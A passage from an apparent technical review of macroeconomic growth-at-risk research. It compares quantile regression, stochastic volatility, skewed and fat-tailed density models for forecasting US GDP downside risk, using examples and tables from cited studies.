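Adrian, Grinberg and colleagues interpret this as a cycle of risk-taking, in which cheap credit and calm markets encourage borrowing that makes the economy more vulnerable to shocks. The rival explanation is that markets and output respond to the same news, but markets respond sooner. Adrian and colleagues argue that this delay alone would not explain why rapid credit growth makes the later losses worse.

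They also try to isolate a causal effect by using the default risk of individual financial firms. A large bank can get into trouble for reasons of its own, and it is big enough to shift the national average. They remove the movements that firms have in common and use the rest as variation in financial conditions that the wider economy did not cause. The change of sign appears again, and the estimated effects are larger. This supports a causal role for banks' default risk, but the test covers only nine countries from late 1999 to 2015 and leaves out credit growth. The evidence on credit booms is also limited, since they make up 8 percent of the main sample. When the global financial crisis is excluded from the sample, the trade-off between present and future risk remains but is less steep.

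### How different shocks reach the tail

If lenders amplify shocks to the economy, many kinds of shock should lower the bottom of the density more than the middle. Loria, Matthes and Zhang (2023), in *Assessing Macroeconomic Tail Risk*, tested this with monthly US industrial production, mostly from 1983 to 2019. They used quantile regression to estimate the 10 percent quantile, the median and the 90 percent quantile of production growth over the next year, then traced how each responded to four kinds of shock. The table shows the average response of the 10 percent quantile over the first year, as a multiple of the median's response.

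| Shock | Response relative to the median |
|---|---|
| Surprise change in monetary policy | 5.9 |
| Rise in corporate credit spreads | 3.7 |
| Oil price above its three-year peak | 3.8 |
| Rise in uncertainty | 4.7 |

Loria and colleagues conclude that the asymmetry comes from how shocks spread through the economy rather than from any particular shock. In simulations, they found no asymmetry in a linear economy but did find it when shocks hit five times as hard during periods of tight credit and weak activity.

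Part of the similarity across shocks follows from the method, so the four results are less independent than they appear. Each estimated quantile is a weighted sum of the NFCI and current production growth, so a shock can affect it only through those two variables. If a shock works mainly through the NFCI, the ratio in the table will be close to the ratio of the NFCI's coefficients in the two quantile regressions, whatever the shock. Loria and colleagues found very similar responses when they set the coefficients on production growth to zero, which suggests that the shocks affect the quantiles mainly through the NFCI.

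Within GDP, investment carries most of the downside risk associated with tight financial conditions.

Some of the risk may also come from abroad. In *Transmission Growth-at-Risk*, a Federal Reserve study, Ma, Stebunovs and Temesvary (2026) separate financial conditions, or how tight credit is now, from financial vulnerabilities, which are slow-moving weaknesses such as high debt and overvalued assets. Their index of foreign vulnerabilities averages 21 economies from 1995 to 2023. In regressions for the 5 percent quantile of US growth, with standardised variables, the coefficient on this index roughly doubled from −0.42 four quarters ahead to −0.86 eight quarters ahead, while the coefficient on US financial conditions shrank from −0.64 to −0.52.

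Adding the foreign variables lowered estimated US growth-at-risk by up to 2 points during the European debt crisis of 2010–12. They made little difference in 2007–09, when the main weaknesses were in the United States. In out-of-sample forecasts eight quarters ahead, including foreign vulnerabilities raised the average predictive density at the realized outcome by 53 percent.

There are two reasons to be cautious about this gain. The first forecasts rely on 20 quarters of data, from 1995 to 1999. Only about one of those quarters should fall below a correct 5 percent quantile, yet the full equation has six coefficients. Foreign vulnerabilities also overlap heavily with American ones. When Ma and colleagues removed the part of the foreign index that moves with US conditions and vulnerabilities, its eight-quarter coefficient shrank from −0.86 to −0.18 but remained statistically significant.

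### Do the two steps contradict each other?

*Robust Econometrics for Growth-at-Risk* criticises the method of *Vulnerable Growth*, although Tobias Adrian co-wrote both papers. Adrian, Sasaki and Wang prove that if tail quantiles are linear in the predictors and growth follows a skewed-t, then ν must be the same in every quarter, whereas the usual procedure estimates a new ν each quarter.

The proof compares two extreme quantiles, for example the 0.1 and 1 percent quantiles. Far enough into the tail of a skewed-t, making the probability ten times smaller multiplies the quantile by 10^(1/ν). This factor is 2.15 if ν is 3 and 1.26 if ν is 10. If ν changes with the NFCI, the ratio between the quantiles must change too.

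Linear quantile regression does not allow that. Each extreme quantile is a constant plus coefficients times the predictors, and the fastest-growing term eventually dominates. If that term is the constant, the NFCI no longer affects the ratio. If it is the NFCI term, the NFCI multiplies both quantiles and cancels out. Either way, neither the ratio nor ν changes from quarter to quarter.

Far out in the tail, the ratio of expected shortfall to the corresponding quantile approaches ν/(ν − 1). If ν is constant, expected shortfall is then a fixed multiple of the quantile and adds no separate information about how risk changes over time.

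The proof requires linearity at every quantile below some level, but users of the method estimate none below 5 percent. They could defend the skewed-t as an approximation for the quantiles below that point. But then the data provide little information about that part of the tail, because lowering an outcome that is already below the 5 percent line does not move the line.

The proposed alternative estimates the tail from extreme outcomes. Adrian, Sasaki and Wang assume that below a threshold m, distances from median growth M follow a Pareto distribution, in which the probability of a distance greater than d is proportional to d^(−ν). They estimate how ν depends on the predictors, using only outcomes below m. They then estimate p, the probability of growth below m under current conditions, by giving more weight to past dates with similar conditions. The extreme quantile is

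Q(τ) = M + (m − M) × (p/τ)^(1/ν)

Suppose median growth is 3 percent, the threshold is −1 percent and p is 20 percent. The 5 percent quantile is then −2.7 percent if ν is 4 and −5 percent if ν is 2. Financial stress can therefore lower the quantile by making bad outcomes more likely, making the tail fatter, or both.

In simulations based on the *Vulnerable Growth* data, the new method usually came closer to the true extreme quantiles than the usual method. This was also true when the simulated ν was constant, which removes the contradiction, so the contradiction cannot explain the whole gap. The simulated scale depends exponentially on the predictors, so the true quantiles are not linear, which puts the usual method at a disadvantage.

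The crisis-year example uses a much longer sample, from 1893 to 2016, and a newspaper-based measure of financial stress. Adrian, Sasaki and Wang set current growth at its historical median and financial stress at its level in the fourth quarter of 2008. The 5 percent quantile of growth over the next year is −10.2 percent under the usual method and −4.6 percent under the new one. With stress at its median, the figures are −2.6 and −1.4 percent.

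They call −10.2 percent implausible, partly because the lowest growth rate in their data is −7.2 percent. That comparison is weak because the estimate applies only to years that begin with stress as severe as in late 2008, and the sample contains few of those. A 5 percent event in such a year could easily be worse than anything in the sample.

The record of past forecasts is better evidence. Growth should have fallen outside the range between the 5 and 95 percent quantiles in about 49 of 488 quarters. It fell outside in 27 quarters under the usual method and 48 under the new one. The usual method gave ranges that were too wide mainly after 1945, when growth became much steadier. The method also lost the asymmetry of the original finding, because its 95 percent quantile rose sharply after the fourth quarter of 2008 while its 5 percent quantile fell.

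A narrower range can be worse, however. After the Wall Street crash of 1929, the usual method put the 5 and 95 percent quantiles for the following year at −6.4 and 6.8 percent, and the new method put them at −2.5 and 0.9 percent. Adrian, Sasaki and Wang find the narrower range more plausible, but the BEA's annual figures show that US GDP fell by 8.5 percent in 1930.

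## Whether greater downside risk requires a skewed density

Growth-at-risk research found that the lower tail of the density for US growth moves much more than the upper tail. As Carriero and colleagues point out, a symmetric density produces the same pattern if its mean falls while its variance rises. The pattern alone is therefore not enough to establish that the density is skewed, although *Vulnerable Growth* says that "recessions are associated with left-skewed distributions".

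### How a bell curve can have an unstable lower tail

Their example has two periods, which roughly correspond to an economy slowing and then entering a recession. The density for the next quarter is normal in both periods.

| | Mean | Standard deviation | 5 percent quantile | 95 percent quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First period | 0 | 1 | −1.65 | 1.65 |
| Second period | −2 | 2 | −5.29 | 1.29 |

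The 5 percent quantile falls by 3.64 points and the 95 percent quantile by 0.36, although neither density is skewed. A lower mean and a higher standard deviation both reduce the lower quantile, but they have opposite effects on the upper quantile. If the mean falls by 1.645 points for every point added to the standard deviation, the upper quantile does not change.

Pooling the two periods in equal parts also gives a skewed unconditional distribution, with a skewness of −0.69.

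If a density is symmetric, its downside can vary more than its upside only when the mean and variance both move. *Macroeconomic and Financial Risks* (Caldara, Scotti and Zhong, 2021) compares expected shortfall, the average outcome in the worst 5 percent of the density, with expected longrise, the average in the best 5 percent. If only the mean moved, the two would rise and fall together, with a correlation near 1. If only the variance moved, they would move in opposite directions, with a correlation near −1. In either case they would be equally volatile. In the paper's real-time densities for US growth one quarter ahead, the correlation is −0.08, and the standard deviation is 2.9 points for shortfall and 2.0 for longrise.

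### Stochastic volatility

A linear VAR with a fixed covariance matrix cannot produce this pattern, but one with stochastic volatility can. For a single variable the model is

y(t) = c + a y(t−1) + √λ(t) × e(t)

log λ(t) = g + k log λ(t−1) + n(t)

where e(t) is a standard normal shock, λ(t) is the variance of this quarter's surprise, and n(t) is a separate normal shock to the logarithm of that variance. The logarithm keeps the variance positive. A rise of 1.39 in log λ quadruples the variance and so doubles the standard deviation. With k close to 1, the change fades slowly, so a turbulent quarter raises the variance of the forecasts that follow.

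The density one quarter ahead is symmetric, because e(t) is equally likely to be positive or negative whatever the variance. The link between high variance and low growth comes from the data, not from the two equations. When output falls sharply, the forecast error is large, so the estimate of λ rises, and the low growth rate lowers the forecast for the next quarter. In the estimates by Carriero and colleagues, the correlation between the volatility of GDP growth and its recent level is −0.26.

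They put this model in a VAR with five variables: GDP growth, unemployment, inflation, the Federal Reserve's policy rate, and the NFCI. They compare it with the quantile regressions of *Vulnerable Growth* and with a third model that can produce skewness. In the third model, the volatilities of all five variables share a common factor, which they interpret as economic uncertainty and which also enters the equations for the variables themselves. A jump in uncertainty can therefore lower growth and raise its variance in the same quarter. The forecasts start in 1985 and use GDP, prices and unemployment as first published, but a later version of the NFCI.

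### What the scores show

The table shows each model's score for GDP growth from 1985 to 2019 divided by quantile regression's score. A value below 1 means the model did better.

| | Stochastic volatility, 1 quarter | Uncertainty factor, 1 quarter | Stochastic volatility, 4 quarters | Uncertainty factor, 4 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent quantile score | 1.135 | 1.006 | 1.016 | 1.111 |
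| CRPS weighted to the left | 0.991 | 1.000 | 0.978 | 1.013 |
| 95 percent quantile score | 0.913 | 0.847 | 0.877 | 0.833 |

None of the differences in the first two rows is statistically significant, and all of those in the last row are. Quantile regression therefore has no demonstrable advantage in the lower tail, the application for which it became known, and does worse in the upper tail. The uncertainty factor, which allows skewness, does not consistently improve on plain stochastic volatility.

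Adding 2020 and 2021 moves the lower-tail scores slightly in favour of stochastic volatility, by 6 percent one quarter ahead and 7 percent four quarters ahead, again without statistical significance. In the upper tail, the gap between the two models' scores becomes very large. After the collapse in the second quarter of 2020, quantile regression put the 95 percent quantile for the third quarter at −12.2 percent, while stochastic volatility widened the density in both directions and put it at 19.3 percent. Actual growth was 29.1 percent. One quarter later, the quantiles from the regression crossed, with the 5 percent quantile at 13.5 percent and the 95 percent quantile at −2.1 percent.

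The results for other variables are less uniform. For inflation a year ahead, stochastic volatility cut the 5 percent quantile score nearly in half. For the change in unemployment, the dangerous tail is the upper one, where stochastic volatility scored 25 percent worse than quantile regression. That difference is not significant, but it is the largest in the study in favour of quantile regression, and unemployment is the variable that rises most reliably in recessions.

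Carriero and colleagues also test whether the simulated forecasts from their two VARs are symmetric, using a 5 percent level, at which a symmetric density should fail about 5 percent of the time. For GDP growth one quarter ahead, the test rejects symmetry on 8 percent of forecast dates under plain stochastic volatility and on 7 percent under the uncertainty factor. Four quarters ahead, the shares are 9 and 19 percent. The first model has symmetry built in at one quarter, so its result there provides little evidence about the economy. The second model's result is more informative because its forecasts for other variables are often skewed. The test rejects symmetry on 37 percent of dates for inflation one quarter ahead and on at least 90 percent for the NFCI.

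To check whether their models could detect skewness, Carriero and colleagues simulated data with a strong negative correlation between shocks to output and shocks to its volatility, which makes the density clearly skewed. In the simulated data, the model with the uncertainty factor forecast the tail better than the other two. It did not do so in the actual data, which is evidence against strong skewness in GDP growth but not against mild skewness.

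They claim that models without skewness can reproduce the greater movement of downside risk, and that the forecast scores give no strong reason to add it. They do not claim that conditional densities are symmetric.

Their results also weaken the evidence that downside risk varies more than upside risk, the pattern both sides are trying to explain. In full-sample estimates, expected shortfall four quarters ahead is 1.7 times as volatile as longrise under quantile regression and 1.6 times under stochastic volatility. In out-of-sample forecasts from 1985 to 2019, the ratios fall to 1.4 and 0.8. One quarter ahead they are 0.8 and 0.9, so the upper tail moved slightly more than the lower one. The asymmetry is still visible around the 2007–09 recession but does not appear regularly in the forecasts.

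### Shocks that lower growth and raise volatility together

The case for skewness begins with the assumption that shocks to growth and shocks to its volatility are independent. Caldara and colleagues drop it. Their model has two equations, shown here with one lag:

z(t) = c + b z(t−1) + m h(t−1) + √H(t) × e(t)

h(t) = k + θ h(t−1) + d z(t−1) + √S × n(t)

where z is growth, h is the logarithm of the variance H, and S sets the size of the volatility shocks. Past volatility can affect growth through m, and past growth can affect volatility through d. These lagged effects can make the density move down and widen, but one quarter ahead it stays symmetric. The skewness comes from a negative correlation between e(t) and n(t).

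With such a correlation, bad draws are multiplied by a larger number, on average, than good draws. In a simulation, Caldara and colleagues set the correlation at −0.8 and S at 0.5. When e = −2, log variance then rises by 1.13 on average, which multiplies the standard deviation by 1.76 and turns the shock into −3.5. When e = +2, log variance falls by the same amount on average, and the shock shrinks to 1.1. The density therefore has a long left tail, even though e and n are both normal.

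The simulation also shows how a bad shock changes the forecast for the following period when volatility is already high.

| | Before the shock | After the shock |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.35 | −0.81 |
| Standard deviation | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Expected shortfall | −1.09 | −2.03 |
| Expected longrise | −0.02 | −0.29 |
| Kelley skewness | −0.34 | −0.34 |

Kelley skewness compares the distances from the median to the 10 and 90 percent quantiles. A value of −0.34 means that 67 percent of the distance between those quantiles lies below the median. The density is clearly skewed, but the shock does not make it more so. Shortfall falls by 0.94 and longrise by 0.27, a gap of 0.67. In a normal density with the same changes in mean and standard deviation, they would have fallen by 0.79 and 0.13, a gap of 0.66. Even in this skewed model, nearly all of the difference between the two falls comes from changes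 in the mean and variance.

Caldara and colleagues estimate the model on US growth and corporate credit spreads from 1947 to 2019 and make real-time forecasts from 1973. The skewness of the predictive density for growth hardly changes over time one quarter ahead. It changes more a year ahead, because bad quarters can accumulate, each one lowering growth and raising the variance of the next. At the one-year horizon, 65 percent of the distance between the 10 and 90 percent quantiles lay below the median during the 1973–75 recession.

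Real-time data weaken both explanations. In estimates based on final data, the correlation between expected growth and its uncertainty is −0.48 one quarter ahead and −0.41 a year ahead. In real-time estimates, it is −0.30 one quarter ahead and +0.13 a year ahead. The difference arises partly because estimates made with hindsight place the fall in US volatility soon after the 1981–82 recession, whereas forecasters at the time could recognise it only gradually.

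### Skewness set by judgement

Some forecasters set the skewness by judgment. The Bank of England draws its inflation fan charts from a two-piece normal distribution, which joins the left half of one bell curve to the right half of another, and its Monetary Policy Committee decides how skewed the chart should be. In the United States, members of the rate-setting committee state only whether they see the risks as balanced or weighted to one side.

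With peak m, and standard deviations s₁ on the left and s₂ on the right, the two-piece normal density is

f(y) = K × exp(−(y − m)²/(2s₁²)) for y below m

f(y) = K × exp(−(y − m)²/(2s₂²)) for y above m

where K = √(2/π)/(s₁ + s₂), so that the halves meet at the peak and the total probability is 1. The probability below the peak is s₁/(s₁ + s₂), and the mean is m + 0.80(s₂ − s₁). Suppose that the most likely growth rate is 2 percent, with s₁ = 3 and s₂ = 2. Growth then has a 60 percent chance of falling short of 2, and its mean is 1.2. A reader who takes the centre of such a chart for the average forecast will be too optimistic by 0.8 points.

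The width of a fan chart is easier to evaluate than its skew. Outcomes can fall mostly on one side of the peak because the committee judged the risks correctly or because it put the peak in the wrong place. Even if the peak is right and the committee correctly puts a 60% probability on one side of it every quarter, it would take 100 independent forecasts, or 25 years, for the expected share of outcomes on that side to be two standard errors from one half. Forecasts a year ahead overlap, so it would take even longer.

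### Skewness estimated from the data

*Modeling and Forecasting Macroeconomic Downside Risk* (Delle Monache, De Polis and Petrella, 2024) estimates asymmetry of the same kind. Its density has a peak μ, a scale σ and a shape parameter ρ between −1 and 1. The scale is σ(1 − ρ) to the left of the peak and σ(1 + ρ) to the right. Without fat tails, this density is the two-piece normal. Adding them gives a skewed-t distribution, in a different form from the one used in *Vulnerable Growth*. In this notation, the example above has σ = 2.5 and ρ = −0.2.

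All three parameters change every quarter according to a rule of the form

next value = A × (signal from the latest forecast error) + B × (current value) + C × (financial conditions)

The signal is the direction in which a change in the parameter would have raised the log score of the forecast just made. If growth comes in below the peak, the next density is skewed further to the left. An error that is large relative to the scale also widens it. At the start of a recession the errors are large and negative, so the density becomes both wider and more negatively skewed. Fat tails limit the influence of extreme quarters. With five degrees of freedom and a symmetric starting point, an error of six scale units changes the shape about twice as much as an error of two, compared with nine times as much under a normal density.

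Their argument reverses that of Carriero and colleagues. The skewness of US growth pooled over 1973 to 2019 is −0.42, which is not significantly different from zero. But if the conditional density is skewed right in expansions and left in recessions, the opposite skews can cancel in the pooled data. A symmetric unconditional distribution is therefore not evidence that the conditional one is symmetric.

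Delle Monache and colleagues test whether a constant ρ is compatible with the data, and reject it at the 1 percent level even when the location and scale are also allowed to change. In simulations with symmetric densities whose mean and variance moved together, the model did not produce spurious skewness. This is the best evidence for skewness because it addresses the rival explanation, that such joint movements account for the greater downside risk. They also report substantial out-of-sample gains over standard volatility models. In *The dynamics of macroeconomic downside risk*, Delle Monache, De Polis and Petrella (2021) find a similar pattern in the euro area, with downside risk especially pronounced since the sovereign debt crisis.

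In their US estimates μ is very stable, so most of the movement in expected growth comes from ρ. The mean of the density is μ plus a multiple of σρ, so left skew lowers the mean even if the peak doesn't move. The long-run mean fell from about 4 percent in the 1970s to about 2.3 percent at the end of 2020, and in the model increasingly negative skewness accounts for roughly two-thirds of the fall. In a model with symmetric densities, the whole fall would come from a lower μ.

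Renzetti (2023), in *Modelling and Forecasting Macroeconomic Risk with Time Varying Skewness Stochastic Volatility Models*, keeps the three features apart. The shocks come from a skew-normal or skewed-t distribution that always has mean 0 and variance 1, so the shape parameter λ changes only the shape. Volatility follows its own equation, as in ordinary stochastic volatility, and the shape follows

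λ(t) = φ λ(t−1) + β × NFCI(t−1) + shock

The estimate of β is −0.26, so tighter financial conditions skew the density to the left. But Renzetti leaves the NFCI out of the volatility equation, arguing that it would move both tails alike. That would be true if the NFCI affected only the variance, but in this model it also affects the mean, and the two-period example shows that the two effects together move the lower tail more. Because the model does not let the NFCI affect the variance, a negative β does not show that the NFCI works through skewness in particular.

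The forecast gains are modest. For one-quarter-ahead forecasts from 1995 to 2019, the single-equation version with skewed-t shocks had an average log score 0.35 higher than quantile regression, a significant improvement, but its 5 percent quantile score was 3 percent worse. The best of the four versions improved the quantile score by 3 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The comparison cannot show what skewness adds because it omits plain stochastic volatility, which also roughly matches quantile regression in the lower tail.

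### A comparison with and without skewness

Ferreira, Mumtaz and Skoblar (2025), in *Stochastic Volatility-in-mean VARs with Time-Varying Skewness*, make the comparison that Renzetti's study lacks. They build each shock in the VAR from two parts:

shock = d(t) × |u(t)| + e(t)

where u(t) is standard normal and e(t) is normal with a changing variance. The absolute value is never negative, so if d(t) is negative the first part can only push the shock down, by a random amount. If d(t) is zero, the shock is normal. Volatility and skewness both depend on the past state of the economy, and both feed back into output, inflation and credit spreads in later quarters. A rise in the skewness of US output shocks, for example, leads to higher output growth.

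The data run from 1875 for the United States and from 1920 for the United Kingdom, so they cover many more recessions than the NFCI does. The forecasts begin in 1975. The table shows the ratio of the model's CRPS, weighted towards both tails, to that of the same VAR with stochastic volatility but no skewness. A ratio below 1 means that including skewness improves the forecasts by this measure.

| | Output | Prices | Credit spread |
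|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.052 | 0.873 | 0.909 |
| United Kingdom | 0.979 | 0.880 | 1.039 |

Skewness significantly improves the forecasts of prices in both countries and of the US credit spread. It makes the forecasts of US output 5 percent worse on average, though not significantly. Point forecasts of US output do improve, by 3 to 4 percent at most horizons, so the feedback from volatility and skewness contains some information about the mean.

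In Ferreira and colleagues' results, the tail-weighted CRPS for US output was 9 percent better than under plain stochastic volatility in the calm years from 1985 to 2007, but 19 percent worse during the disinflation of 1981–83 and 7 percent worse in both 2008–14 and the pandemic. Their conclusion that the gains appear in periods of economic stress does hold for the pandemic when the competitor is a model in which skewness evolves independently of the economy. The estimated skewness of US output shocks mostly fluctuates around zero, and its negative episodes, such as the Great Depression and the 2007–09 crisis, are imprecisely estimated.

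### What would tell the two explanations apart

The difficulty is that a change in skewness usually changes the mean and variance too. Suppose growth normally has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, and d in Ferreira and colleagues' formula then drops from 0 to −3. The mean falls to −0.4, the standard deviation rises to 2.7, and the skewness becomes −0.30.

| | 5 percent quantile | 95 percent quantile |
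|---|---|---|
| Before the change | −1.3 | 5.3 |
| After the change | −5.1 | 3.8 |
| Normal density with the same new mean and variance | −4.8 | 4.0 |

A forecaster who used the normal density in the last row would get the shape wrong, but would miss each quantile by less than 0.3 points and lose an average of only 0.007 in log score per quarter. A difference that small would take roughly a thousand quarters, all as risky as this one, to reach two standard errors. The tie between the two kinds of model in 140 quarters of US data is therefore to be expected whether or not the density is this skewed, but it is evidence against much stronger skewness.

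The signs of the forecast errors can help show whether the density is skewed or merely shifts down and widens. To check, one can divide each error by the standard deviation that a symmetric model predicted and keep the quarters in which that standard deviation was high. In those quarters, large positive and large negative errors should be equally common if the density merely shifts and widens, but the large errors should be mostly negative if it is skewed. Growth in the third quarter of 2020 was far above forecasts at a time of very high predicted variance, but the economy was reopening after a shutdown, so that quarter is a poor guide to ordinary recessions.

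A fair test also needs two models that differ only in skewness. Both should let financial conditions affect the mean and variance, but only one should let them affect skewness. The forecasts should use real-time data. One country has too few recessions for this test, so it would have to pool countries or industries. Caldara, Mumtaz and Zhong, using a model whose volatility responds to shocks, find that tail risk is severely asymmetric in some US sectors and minimally so in others. The most and least asymmetric sectors would be a good place to start, since allowing for skewness should improve forecasts for the most asymmetric and leave forecasts for the least asymmetric unchanged.

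## Fat tails: how often extreme quarters should be expected

A symmetric density can have fat tails, with extreme outcomes in both directions more common than under a normal density with the same variance. A higher variance stretches the whole curve without making the tails fatter. Under a normal density, an outcome at least four standard deviations below the mean has a probability of about 0.00003 whatever the variance.

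Most fat-tailed forecasting models use Student's t distribution. With 5 degrees of freedom and the same variance as the normal, it gives a quarter at least four standard deviations below the mean a probability of about 0.0018. Such a quarter would be expected about once in 140 years, compared with once in 7,900 years under the normal.

| Outcome at least this far below the mean | Normal | Student's t, 5 degrees of freedom |
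|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 15.9% | 12.7% |
| 2 standard deviations | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.13% | 0.59% |
| 4 standard deviations | 0.003% | 0.18% |
| 5 standard deviations | 0.00003% | 0.07% |

Fat tails make extreme outcomes more likely but moderately bad ones less likely. The t gives a lower probability than the normal until about 1.9 standard deviations from the mean, where the two columns cross. Suppose growth has a mean of 2 percent and a standard deviation of 3 points. The probability of negative growth is then 25 percent under the normal and 21 percent under the t. Growth-at-risk is also slightly milder under the t, at −2.7 percent against −2.9 percent. Only expected shortfall is worse under the t, at −4.7 percent against −4.2 percent. Studies that score nothing beyond the 5 percent quantile can therefore hardly detect fat tails.

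A forecaster could instead widen the normal density until a four-standard-deviation fall has the same 0.18 percent probability. This would raise the standard deviation from 3 to 4.1 points and the probability of negative growth to 31 percent.

The usual summary of tail thickness is kurtosis, the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the squared variance. It equals 3 for a normal density and 9 for a t density with 5 degrees of freedom.

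### A normal density with a random variance

Student's t is a mixture of normal densities with different variances. A t-distributed shock can be written as

shock = σ × e / √h

where e is standard normal and h is a positive random number that averages 1 (a chi-squared variable divided by its degrees of freedom). A small h produces a large shock. With 5 degrees of freedom, the standard deviation σ/√h is more than twice σ in 6 percent of quarters and more than three times σ in 1 percent.

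Stochastic volatility also mixes normal densities with different variances, so it fattens the tails of the unconditional distribution. But h is drawn afresh every quarter, while stochastic volatility changes slowly, so the two produce very different forecasts after a shock.

Two economies can have the same histogram of past growth but different chances of an extreme quarter next. In an invented example, the standard deviation of growth in both economies is 2 points in nine-tenths of quarters and 6 points in the rest, the turbulent ones, which gives a kurtosis of 8.3. In the first economy, each quarter's standard deviation is independent of the last. In the second, a turbulent quarter has an 80 percent chance of being followed by another. If growth comes in 12 points below its mean, the quarter was almost certainly turbulent. The probability that growth is at least 6 points below its mean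 in the next quarter is then 1.7 percent in the first economy and 13 percent in the second. After a long calm, it is still 1.7 percent in the first but 0.5 percent in the second.

### Output growth across countries

Fagiolo, Napoletano and Roventini (2006), in *How Do Output Growth Rate Distributions Look Like?*, measured tail thickness with a family of densities proportional to

exp(−(1/b) × |(y − m)/a|^b)

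where m is the centre, a the scale and b the shape. With b = 2 the density is normal. With b = 1 it is a Laplace density, which has a sharp peak and fat tails, and a smaller b makes the tails fatter still. For quarterly US GDP growth from 1947 to 2005, the estimate of b is 1.18 with a standard error of 0.15, and the kurtosis is 4.3. Monthly industrial production gives 0.99 over the same years and 0.62 if the data start in 1921, which brings in the Great Depression.

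They also fitted the density to industrial production in 13 OECD countries from 1975 to 1998. The estimates of b range from 0.81 in Denmark to 1.65 in Canada, and only Canada's is within two standard errors of the value for a normal distribution. The skewness is slight, and it is positive in about as many countries as it is negative.

The thickness of the tails far from the centre is much harder to establish. A fall of four standard deviations has a probability of 0.0017 under the Laplace density, and almost the same probability under the t with 5 degrees of freedom. At six standard deviations the t's probability is nearly three times the Laplace's, but no GDP series is long enough to distinguish the two that far out. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) raises this problem about a study by Williams and colleagues, which fitted the Cauchy distribution, a t with one degree of freedom,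 to GDP growth in almost every country, using at most 61 observations for each.

Pooled data also cannot separate one-off shocks from slow changes in variance. If shocks are always normally distributed but their standard deviation halves midway through the sample, the pooled kurtosis is 4.1, close to the 4.3 in US GDP. Fagiolo and colleagues removed outliers and autocorrelation, which raised b only to 1.27, and they found no clear evidence of a changing variance, even though US output became much steadier in the 1980s, in the middle of their sample. Kiss, Mazur and colleagues (2021) allowed for such changes in quarterly US data and found that a normal distribution then described the shocks to GDP growth well, but not the shocks to unemployment or the corporate bond spread.

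Fagiolo and colleagues found that US GDP growth has thinner tails when measured over more quarters. Extreme quarters seldom follow one another, so fat tails matter less when forecasting growth over a year than over a single month or quarter.

### Rare shocks in a structural model

GDP growth combines many kinds of shock, and a sum of independent shocks is closer to a normal distribution than the individual shocks are. In *Rare Shocks, Great Recessions*, Cúrdia, Del Negro and Greenwald (2013) therefore estimated the tails of each shock separately. They used a well-known structural model of the US economy, whose equations describe the decisions of households, firms and the central bank. They fitted the model, which has seven shocks, to seven quarterly series from late 1964 to early 2011. Each shock follows the formula above, and in some versions σ also drifts over time.

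The estimation is Bayesian, so it combines the data with a prior belief about the degrees of freedom. The table shows the average estimate for each shock. Lower numbers mean fatter tails.

| Shock | Constant volatility, prior mean 6 | Changing volatility, prior mean 6 | Changing volatility, prior mean 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households' discount rate | 3.9 | 5.3 | 5.5 |
| Productivity | 4.2 | 5.6 | 7.5 |
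| Efficiency of investment | 6.0 | 6.1 | 9.2 |
| Wage markup | 6.1 | 6.9 | 10.8 |
| Government spending | 5.9 | 7.6 | 11.4 |
| Price markup | 6.5 | 8.2 | 12.3 |
| Monetary policy | 3.1 | 8.1 | 8.2 |

The large monetary policy shocks cluster in the late 1970s and early 1980s. A model with constant volatility can explain them only as draws from a very fat-tailed distribution, but a model that lets σ drift can explain them by higher volatility in those years instead. For the discount rate, which affects households' choice between spending now and later, the tails stay fat under either prior. Most of the other estimates depend heavily on the prior, although the model fitted best with the prior mean of 6.

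A single shock that follows a Student-t distribution with 6 degrees of freedom should exceed four standard deviations in either direction an average of 0.54 times in 200 quarters, compared with 0.012 times for a normal shock. Seven Student-t shocks would together produce nearly four of these events in 200 quarters, while seven normal shocks would produce fewer than one in 2,000 quarters.

To test how much this matters for recessions, Cúrdia and colleagues recalculated history with every h set to 1. The 2007–09 recession then shrinks to about the size of the mild one in 1990–91. Part of this drop is built into the exercise, which shrinks the largest shocks the most and doesn't replace the lost volatility. They also note that ordinary shocks could have the same effect as large ones if the economy amplifies them, in which case the fat tails would result from using a linear model.

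Allowing for fat tails also changes the estimated volatility, and therefore the width of later forecasts. The estimated volatility of US output growth was 1.7 times as high in 1981 as in 1994 with normal shocks, but 1.3 times as high with t-distributed shocks. Switching to t-distributed shocks also raised the estimated probability that volatility was no higher in 2011 than in 2005 from 17 to 31 percent, because the model could attribute the crisis to a few rare shocks instead of a lasting rise in volatility.

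### Fat tails in vector autoregressions

Cúrdia and colleagues did not test forecasts, but *Forecasting with VAR Models* (Chiu, Mumtaz and Pinter, 2015) did, using monthly US data from 1959 to 2011 on industrial production, inflation, a short-term interest rate and share prices. It compared four VARs, which combined either normal or t-distributed shocks with either constant or stochastic volatility. The shocks to industrial production had about 4 or 5 degrees of freedom even with stochastic volatility, while those to inflation and the interest rate were close to normal.

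Karlsson, Mazur and Nguyen (2021), in *Vector autoregression models with skewness and heavy tails*, added skewness to the comparison. In their models a shock has the form

shock = γ × w + √w × (normal shock)

where w is a random variance, high in a few months and moderate in the rest, and γ sets the skewness. If γ is negative, a month with a high variance also has a low mean, so the left tail is fatter than the right. If γ is zero, the shock is t-distributed. They used monthly US data from 1970 to 2019 on industrial production, inflation, unemployment and the VIX, an index of expected stock market volatility.

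All three studies report the log marginal likelihood, which is the sum of the log scores of a model's one-step-ahead joint forecasts of all variables over the whole sample. The table shows the gain over a model with normal shocks and constant volatility. The sizes of the gains are not comparable across columns because the data differ. The last column uses the model versions in which each variable has its own tail thickness.

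| | Cúrdia and colleagues | Chiu and colleagues | Karlsson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing volatility alone | 34 | 1,094 | 157 |
| Fat tails alone | 142 | 408 | 97 |
| Both | 154 | 1,127 | 171 |
| Both, with skewness | not tested | not tested | 179 |

In every column the two separate gains add up to more than the joint gain, so changing volatility and fat tails partly explain the same large shocks. Once volatility can change, fat tails add 120, 33 and 14 points. They matter most in the structural model and least in the VARs, where changing volatility accounts for most of the gain. The split between the two is imprecise even within one study. When Cúrdia and colleagues estimated the same model with another algorithm, the gain from adding changing volatility to fat tails rose from about 11 points to 47, a difference they call puzzling.

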